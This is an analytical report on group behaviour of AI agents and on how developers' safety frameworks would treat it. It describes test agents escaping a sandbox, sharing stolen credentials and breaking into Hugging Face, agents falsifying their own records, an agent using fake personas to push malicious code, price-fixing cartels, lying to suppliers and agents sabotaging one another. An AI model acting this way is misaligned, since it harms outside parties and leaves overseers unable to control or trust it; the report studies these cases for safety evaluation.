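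The investigators' visit was originally planned to last about two days, which would have produced a much weaker report. At first they had about 80 transcripts, and later about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back a third time and supplied most of the rest. To check the final set, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one, succeeding for 99. They learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but they could have missed subtler ones.

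A bigger weakness is that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The same model had also powered about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

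There may have been no practical alternative to relying on a model. Anthropic did the same when it searched its test records for cases of Claude reaching the internet, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts. The main figures from the OpenAI case are fairly reliable, since they come from large sets of records that the investigators could sample and cross-check, but the accounts of individual agents' motives deserve more caution.

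### Coordination in a British government test

A smaller case occurred later the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

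The group behaviour was a small part of this. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

The most serious conduct came mainly from one agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Anderson describes this as coordination between agents, but AISI's account says it was mostly one agent using several names.

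AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it had to go beyond its task to finish, but agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI is not certain whether or when the agents understood that their targets were real. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

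### A group, or many copies of one model

Hundreds of agents might attack the same company because they influence one another, or because they are copies of one model and share a fault. A developer could find a shared fault by testing a single agent.

There is good evidence that the copies shared a fault. Tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. After OpenAI cleared the board in July, agents got back onto the internet about 16 hours before the first confirmed message on the replacement board, so they did not need it to start breaking rules.

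Anderson similarly argues that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, and that such an agent may have been easy to persuade. He considers it unclear how strongly the behaviour spread between agents, and thinks a shared feature of their surroundings can also cause many copies to fail in the same way at once. The impossible tasks and the shared package store fit that description.

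But a shared fault does not explain how the agents then acted together. PHASEONE10841 asked on the board for Hugging Face credentials, another agent found them, and hundreds of agents built on that agent's discoveries within hours. Copies working separately would each have had to repeat every step. An agent working alone would also have had no reason to damage its own chances for an experiment whose results it would never see.

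It is less clear how much working together helped the agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Their judgement depends partly on summaries by a model that may have exaggerated the agents' coordination. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated group found about as many software flaws as separate agents that used the same number of tokens. He expects teamwork to help more in a real attack, where the steps build on one another and speed matters. OpenAI could measure the difference by repeating the test with the same model, tasks and budgets, but giving each agent its own package store.

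The cheating is best read as a fault of the individual copies, and the break-in, at the scale it reached, as group behaviour. AISI's case divides the same way, but the group behaviour was much weaker, since most of the harm did not depend on a second agent.

Even this division is imprecise. The research model was partly trained in May and June, while the first message board was running, and training rewarded some of the cooperation that took place. By July, a copy that looked for other agents as soon as it got stuck may have been repeating behaviour that earlier copies had learned as a group.

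## Controlled experiments and pre-release tests on groups of agents

A developer has to test several agents together to learn what they do to one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such tests. It came out on 13 August 2026, a month after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face and more than six months after Moltbook opened, too late to help anyone anticipate either event. But it does help to judge whether such tests would have worked if run earlier.

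### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code.

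With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (3.2 per million). However, about half of the group's flaws were outside the directories that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Excluding those flaws lowers the group's rate to about 4.9 per million, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. The independent agents found so few flaws that the remaining gap could be due to chance, though only barely.

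This experiment most resembles the OpenAI case, where agents also shared hacking techniques on a message board. Anthropic's agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, so the test shows that a group can divide up this sort of work. But Anthropic supplied the forum, while OpenAI's agents made their own even though OpenAI intended them to work alone. A test that supplies a forum can't predict whether agents will make one themselves. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports on eight simulations by the company Emergence AI, in which agents teamed up to get around safety restrictions.

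Anthropic's groups did much worse when the agents had to build on one another's work. In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. In the groups of 80 that ran on older models, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but most of these changes never made it into the game. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely by avoiding one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still finished most of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, as was also the case when Seymour Cash was appointed to manage Anthropic's office shop.

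### Prices and queues

Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete in a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and set their own prices. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise its own profit. Textbook theory predicts that prices will fall to roughly the wholesale price, because any seller can win customers by charging a penny less than the others.

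When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The second result is more worrying because anyone looking for collusion would have no messages between the agents to check.

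This is the Australian government's example of two shops, run with real models. No recorded episode matches it closely. The agents in Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, mostly bargained in pairs over one-off items, so they had little opportunity to fix a market price.

A different experiment, run by Anthropic, closely resembles an incident involving OpenAI's agents. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In early July, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents took down the package store they shared. A developer that had seen Anthropic's result beforehand would have had good reason to limit how often each agent could use a shared service.

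Anthropic attributes failures like this partly to how similarly the agents behave. In one project, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

The stories suggest another explanation for some of Moltbook's recurring themes. Agents in separate runs could not have copied the title from one another, and no person suggested it. Similarly, many agents running on the same model might write about consciousness when they join a forum for agents because the model tends to do that. This would look like a fashion spreading through the forum, but it would not be group behaviour, because each agent would have done the same without the others.

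### Whom agents believe

Two of Anthropic's experiments are about trust. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent about this. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could identify the liar from the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

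In the second, four agents discussed two options and then voted. Suppose they are hiring, and all four know the same two good things about Ana. Each also knows one important thing in Ben's favour that the others don't know. Ben is the better candidate, but each agent starts out preferring Ana, so the group will choose him only if its members share what they know and take one another seriously.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of agents on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Yet a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

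Both results are relevant to the incident in which one agent invented a contact list and the others tried to recover it. The first experiment shows that agents can be slow to doubt a source, and the second shows that a group can stick to a shared belief even when one member knows it is wrong. But in the incident, humans repeatedly told the agents that there was no list. Neither experiment included a person correcting the group, so a developer could not have learned from even terrible scores that agents would ignore human correction.

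### Three agents in one codebase

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. It did not tell the copies about one another. Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and fought back. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

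Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, but that figure makes its behaviour look gentler than it was. In some runs, one agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done. In several others, the agents agreed to a contest between the three versions of the program, and the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up the task their instructions had set, which a person who had asked for the program in Go would probably not consider a success.

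The experiment resembles a situation in which two colleagues' agents edit the same code repository, which Reid and colleagues identified as a common way for agents to meet by accident. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details of the original case. The test therefore did not predict that case, but it might help prevent another, as the agents behaved far worse than two people with conflicting instructions normally would.

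### Vending-Bench Arena

Anthropic's August experiments were research, and the company does not present them as a condition for releasing a model. Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, is more closely connected to releases. A model starts with $500, runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

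In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Later Claude models differed widely in their behaviour. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still joined cartels in May, but less than earlier models had, and the testers found none of the deception or power-seeking they had seen before.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena game against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a rival's offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still appear about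 one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with other agents much more overall.

The next round, in July, put Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Sol persuaded the others to sell drinks for at least $2.15 a bottle. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle. As soon as they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

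Sellers who agree on a price are each tempted to undercut it. Suppose customers want 300 bottles and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three sellers keep to the agreement, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If one drops its price by a cent, it sells all 300 and makes $192.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol (the GPT model) broke two and Kimi broke one, according to Andon Labs' count in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts don't adjust for how many truces each model made. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later made similar proposals. It also invented quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers, which it could have done without a rival vending machine nearby.

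### Whether training was the cause

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 offers an explanation for the earlier misconduct. The company had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this training had accidentally contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour. It removed the training for Opus 4.8.

The change reduced the model's earnings in the simulation. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 finished Vending-Bench 2, the single-player version, with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the new model fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals with other agents. The company was already working on training to restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

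Anderson writes that the bad behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed the training. This seems right for deception but too strong for price-fixing, since Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels. OpenAI's Sol also proposed a price floor. Agents may need no special training to form a cartel, only an instruction to make as much money as possible and some way to observe or contact competitors.

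Even for deception, the evidence is a comparison between two models that probably differ in many ways besides the business training. Anthropic could test the explanation properly by training two models that differ only in that training and putting both in the Arena.

### An independent test of conformity

Academic researchers have tested larger groups of agents than Anthropic has, though on a much simpler task. In a *Science Advances* study that Öz reports on, Giordano De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of agents running on ten Claude, GPT and Llama models. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it all the other agents' choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

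Most models leaned towards the more popular option, and the strength of this pull, which the researchers call the "majority force", was the only number that differed between models. The same mathematics describes how atoms line up in a magnet. In the simplest version of that magnet model, an agent picks the leading option with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where β is the majority force, m is the leading option's share minus the other's, and tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

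Suppose 60 of 100 agents favour option A, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, an agent asked to choose again picks A about 55% of the time. That is less than A's current 60%, so the lead shrinks. If β is 3, the agent picks A about 77% of the time, and the lead grows until nearly everyone agrees. The pattern changes at β = 1.

Groups of agents could agree only up to a certain size, about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. These models are fairly old, but more capable models could generally agree in larger groups, so newer ones might well do the same.

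Agents probably conform less readily on a real forum than in this experiment, where they saw every other agent's choice and had nothing else to consider. On Moltbook, most posts got no comments, and the agents that posted most changed least. De Marzo also warns that well-behaved agents could settle on a harmful choice through conformity alone, but the study did not test this because its options were meaningless. More direct evidence of that risk comes from the OpenAI agent that carried on hacking partly because its peers were doing it.

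### Which group tests come before a release

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a section on searching with several agents, according to its table of contents. The Opus 4.6 card reported that a group of agents scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Anderson was therefore not quite correct to write in August 2026 that the only group tests in system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

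| Claude model | Date of card | Group test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Searching with several agents |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | BrowseComp |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | BrowseComp and ProgramBench, including teams of 3 or 5 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | BrowseComp and ProgramBench, including teams of 5 or 10 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | ProgramBench |

All of these tests measure performance. In ProgramBench, for example, agents rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation, and can send one another messages and share code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent, and finished 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a large token budget. The scores cover accuracy, speed, tokens and cost, so they would not fall if one agent lied to another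 on the way to the right answer.

Anderson's broader complaint, that developers do not measure how groups tend to behave, therefore holds up better than his list. Anthropic could partly address it by reading the messages these teams already send and counting how often agents deceive one another, follow a teammate's bad instruction, or look for unofficial channels.

The status of Vending-Bench Arena is less clear than Anderson suggests. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 discusses Andon Labs' findings from Vending-Bench 2, where the model has no rival shops. Andon Labs published the model's Arena results on its own site. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes a Vending-Bench result. Neither the Opus 5 card nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on Vending-Bench.

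Anderson's list includes no group tests from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This is only weak evidence that their cards had none in August, because he overlooked several of Anthropic's.

Tests on single agents occasionally touch on the same problem. Before Opus 4.8 came out, the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran it through 346 simulated scenarios. They found only one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour towards AI safety measures, in which another AI system had told the model to take part. Some of OpenAI's agents showed similar deference six weeks later. One case is far too little to predict a mass break-in, but it suggests that a developer could look for this weakness without assembling a group of agents.

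### Whether a bad result can delay a release

Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 card that its risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". It reports the group scores in a separate chapter on capabilities. A better group score could still affect the risk assessment indirectly, for instance by changing the company's view of how much research its models can automate.

Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that input from external evaluators contributes to its risk judgements and launch decisions, so a company like Andon Labs could also affect a release by reporting a cartel. But Anthropic released Opus 4.8 even though the model still joined cartels, and the clearest response to the earlier misconduct was a change to the next model's training.

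This effect is real and may be sensible, since price-fixing among agents running simulated vending machines is a poor reason to hold back a model that people mainly use for other things. It also means that group tests currently serve more as feedback for the developer than as a barrier to release.

Real incidents appear to have had more influence. In the same September card, Anthropic cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", though it still released the model.

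### Small groups and pretend money

Most of these tests would miss behaviour that only a few agents start. If each agent had a 1 in 500 chance of setting up an unauthorised message board that the others would then join, a team of five would produce a board in about 1% of runs. A group of 1,200, about the size of OpenAI's, would produce one in 91% of runs. A developer could run the small test dozens of times, see no boards, and reasonably conclude that its agents stick to the official channels.

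The agents in Anthropic's August experiments were also all Claude models. Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. Those differences could make sudden collective failures rarer, but they could also cause misunderstandings that a group of copies would never have. The Arena is better in this respect because it mixes models from different developers. Anthropic (2026) used 14 models from six developers in a separate set of simulations on agent misconduct that summer, so there is no practical reason to limit a group experiment to one company's models.

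The made-up stakes are harder to fix. Models are fairly good at noticing when a task is artificial. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell real tasks from artificial copies 79% of the time. A model that suspects it is playing a business game might lie about a supplier's price because it treats bluffing as part of the game, or it might behave better than usual because it expects a grader to read its messages. We therefore don't know whether the simulations exaggerate or understate misconduct.

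### Which episodes a test could have predicted

Runaway exchanges would have been the easiest to predict. A developer could put two agents in a channel, have every message trigger a reply, give them a finite task, and count the messages they send after finishing it. The test doesn't need a large group or realistic stakes. Evan Ratliff, the journalist whose agents spent hours planning a hike, effectively ran it by accident for $30. The result depends heavily on the software that triggers the agents, so a platform such as Lindy or Slack could run a more informative version than the model's developer could.

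The queue experiment could have predicted the outage at OpenAI, and the trust experiments could have predicted that agents would believe a contact list that one of them had made up. For Moltbook, tests of conformity and of agents' favourite subjects might have predicted repetitive posts, but not a crustacean religion or that people would promote it.

Anticipating the attack on Hugging Face would have needed a much more specific test, with impossible tasks, a shared place to store files, large reasoning budgets and hundreds of agents. OpenAI was already running such a test. It graded each agent on its own tasks, but in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, staff had seen an agent using a message board. OpenAI could have had a warning without a new experiment if it had treated what its agents were writing to one another as a test result.

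Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the British government's test, where agents found accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on public websites. A developer that starts every test with a clean environment would never see this, but it could easily leave one run's files in place for the next.

xAI probably would not have caught the Morse code transfer by testing Grok agents together, however many it used, because the loss depended on a payment bot built by another company, Bankr. Bankr had later rebuilt the bot without its protection against Grok's replies, and was in a much better position to test the new version with Grok.

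Agents have repeatedly formed price-fixing cartels in tests, with models from more than one developer, but none of the recorded episodes involves a cartel among deployed agents.

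## What the frameworks' triggers say, applied to the episodes

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 although the model still joined price-fixing cartels in a simulation. The release broke none of the company's own rules, because no trigger in its safety framework concerns cartels. Moltbook, the Morse code transfer and the all-night conversations at Anthropic's shop also fall far below the developers' thresholds. The Hugging Face break-in is an exception because one of the two models behind it had already crossed a threshold, but that threshold concerns how well a single model can hack.

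### The versions in force

| Episode | Date | Framework in force |
|---|---|---|
| All-night conversations at Anthropic's shop | 2025 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 |
| Moltbook opens | 27 January 2026 | Anthropic's version 2.2, then 3.0 from 24 February; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| Morse code transfer | 4 May 2026 | xAI's own framework, under California's Senate Bill 53 |
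| OpenAI's agents leave their first messages | 12 May 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | The same, plus OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |

The dates for earlier versions of Anthropic's framework come from the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the day OpenAI's agents started their second message board.

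OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets California and EU law, and described the older Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the company still used its levels in September, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra.

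### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic lists four thresholds in version 3.4, each with its own plan for what to do once a model crosses it.

| Threshold | Operative words | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them | Keep or improve current protections, such as filters and access controls |
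| New chemical or biological weapons | Systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" such weapons now require | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets", and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the risk in public Risk Reports |
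| Automated research | Systems able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" what large teams of leading researchers do | Log and analyse all critical AI development, among other measures |

This wording allows Anthropic to consider more than one model at a time. The company would consider its automated research threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. That would take many copies working at once, so a group's ability can count towards the threshold, but only as research output.

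The misalignment threshold matches the recorded episodes most closely because it depends on where AI systems work and what they might do there, as well as on how capable they are. But crossing it commits Anthropic only to reporting, not to stopping. In version 3.0 of its framework, the company separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot follow the industry recommendations on its own.

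The measure most likely to expose an unofficial message board falls under the automated research threshold, which has nothing to do with groups. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. A developer that did this might well discover agents cooperating in secret.

### OpenAI's levels and severity lines

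OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified what they should be.

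Measured in dollars, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least 200 times higher than the one in its newer Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk of a model contributing materially to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident.

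OpenAI uses the two lines to choose which risks to prepare for, not as triggers for action. It then sets levels of ability that would make those risks more likely. A model can therefore cross a level without having harmed anyone, and abilities that OpenAI does not track could cause a disaster even if no model had crossed one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. A group of agents could reasonably count as such a system, but the framework's capability levels describe what "the model" can do. OpenAI also lists abilities that need more research. The closest of these to group behaviour is a model "colluding with oversight models", the AI systems meant to check its work.

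In 2025, three other developers took a similar approach, mainly measuring what a model could do or help a person do. The September version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and also addressed models that might resist human control. Under Meta's February framework, the test was whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. xAI's August framework covered malicious use and loss of control, and relied heavily on benchmark scores.

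### Moltbook

An episode registers only if the framework covers it (unit), it is serious enough (severity) and the developer hears of it (channel).

Moltbook easily meets the channel condition. The forum was public, and anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI could read it.

Moltbook fails on unit, because owners chose their agents' models and no single developer was responsible for the whole forum. It would have failed on severity even if every agent had run on Claude, because the thresholds in Anthropic's version 2.2 concerned weapons and automated AI research. The forum's crustacean religion and the 356,389 token posts made there in a day are not evidence of either.

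Version 3.0 replaced that text four weeks after the launch. Some Moltbook agents had access to their owners' email and passwords, which a critic could cite under the current misalignment threshold as sensitive assets, at least to the owner. But an agent that damages one person's inbox does not make a global catastrophe more likely.

OpenAI's category of harmful manipulation seems a better fit, because it includes "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion", and a forum of agents is an obvious place to run one. However, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not set levels for it like those for cyberattacks, so there is no level for a group to cross. It also expects monitoring after release to work better than testing a model beforehand, which is sensible for a risk that depends on how many agents take part. In any case, Moltbook's agents did not run a campaign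 on anything like the scale OpenAI has in mind.

### The Morse code transfer

After Grok translated an attacker's message, Bankrbot sent tokens worth at most $200,000 from Grok's wallet. California's law requires major AI companies to explain in their frameworks how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which Fortune (2026) describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The loss was at most one five-thousandth of that dollar amount, so it does not meet the severity condition.

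If Grok's wallet had held $2 billion, Grok would arguably have contributed to a catastrophe in the legal sense, because the payment could not have happened without its reply. A capability trigger still would not have fired, because translating Morse code is not a dangerous ability and no sensible developer would hold back a model for having it. The danger came from a payment bot that treated Grok's words as instructions.

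The unit condition is therefore not met, however large the loss. xAI could have measured every ability Grok had and found nothing wrong. To see the problem, it would have had to analyse Grok together with Bankrbot, which xAI did not build and which Bankr rewrote.

### The all-night conversations

Anthropic ran Claudius and Seymour Cash, the two agents in its office shop, on its own models. Its staff found the conversations in the morning, so the channel condition holds. The unit condition also nearly holds, because one company was responsible for the whole system.

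The harm was again too small to meet the trigger. The two agents wasted some tokens and congratulated each other on their "ultimate" achievements. Assuming each turn takes ten seconds and costs at most $3, a single conversation would need at least 333 million turns, or more than a century, to lose $1 billion.

A million conversations that each wasted $1,000 would reach OpenAI's $1 billion threshold much sooner. But the threshold applies to a single incident, and a developer could fairly say that a million small losses at a million companies are not one incident. This leaves a gap for group behaviour, which can do a little damage in many places at once. Ordinary budgets, though, would stop most such losses long before they added up to a catastrophe.

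Capability triggers are also poorly suited to this kind of failure, because they are meant to fire when a model becomes too good at something. Claudius and Seymour were bad at ending a conversation, and a more capable pair might have stopped sooner. A developer that watches only for dangerous abilities will tend to miss failures caused by a lack of ability, even when many agents share them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

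OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that powered about 5% of the attacking agents, as High for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

The Preparedness Framework warns that if such a model can also work independently for long periods and get around sandboxing (the barriers that seal off a test environment), it could compromise OpenAI's "ability to track and mitigate all other risks". The warning, which OpenAI wrote fifteen months before its agents escaped from a sandbox, closely fits July's events.

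Sol had therefore met a trigger before the break-in, which obliged OpenAI to have several protections, including safeguards against misaligned behaviour during "large-scale internal deployment". It is debatable whether the July test was such a deployment, because the answer depends on whether you count people or agents. OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used the research model, which powered the other 95% of attackers, but the company ran tens of thousands of agents at once.

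In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already accused OpenAI of breaching this requirement by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex at the High level without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but the requirement itself, in the next column, has no such condition. The Midas Project's reading seems at least as natural as OpenAI's, and in any case the July agents worked for days without direction.

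The framework also helped create the conditions for the break-in. It requires OpenAI to assess how dangerous a model is by testing a version that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds. This is reasonable, since attackers will try to remove the refusals too. But in July it meant running agents without their usual protections in a sandbox they could escape, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first account of the incident.

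The Frontier Governance Framework has a separate category for loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. The agents plainly did that. However, the second of OpenAI's three tiers for this risk applies only to a model that can reliably avoid detection, even by a monitor that reads its chain of thought. The July agents planned openly in their chains of thought, so by this measure they were not especially dangerous, even though they broke into Hugging Face.

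Only the unit condition fails here, and only for the group. OpenAI's triggers covered hacking and escape by a model, but had no level for hundreds of agents that recruit one another, divide up the work and pass on stolen credentials.

### Whether the models had reached Critical

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

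Four days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, reported that several critics thought its models had met this standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the research model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack did not meet the standard, OpenAI needed to explain how the standard worked. The founder of the Midas Project agreed that the models met it on a plain reading, but noted that "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

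OpenAI did not answer the question at the time. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. The statement gives no rating for the research model, which did most of the hacking.

The evidence for the first route to Critical, which requires flaws in "many" critical systems, is weak. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, but mostly in two organisations' software, Artifactory (the package store) and Hugging Face's own systems.

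It is much harder to tell whether the incident qualifies under the second route. OpenAI concludes in its own technical report that agents can work together to "successfully attack hardened production environments". The agents also had less direction than the definition allows. Nobody gave them the general goal of attacking Hugging Face, and they came up with it while trying to pass a test.

OpenAI has one good reply, though it has not made it in these statements. The definition covers what the model can do, but a group carried out this attack. If Wijk and colleagues are right that a lone agent probably could not have matched some of the group's results, the attack is weaker evidence of what any single copy can do, especially if it relied heavily on teamwork.

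But this reply conflicts with another of OpenAI's rules. The framework calls for testing models with the best available scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and helps it work) and treating any one-off test as a lower bound on what the model can do. Software that runs 700 copies of a model and lets them share notes is a scaffold, and a well-funded attacker could build one. On that reading, what the group did is fair evidence of what the model can do with a scaffold.

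The critics have the better argument on the second route, though it is not conclusive, because "novel" and "hardened" are vague and OpenAI's rules call for an overall judgement. But the company should at least have published a rating for the research model and the reasons for it.

### Astra, and what a Critical rating changes

OpenAI gave a different model, Astra, a Critical rating soon afterwards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level, which implies that the research model never received the rating.

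The evidence came from tests of Astra's own skill, none of which required a second agent. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer set of 20, on which Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

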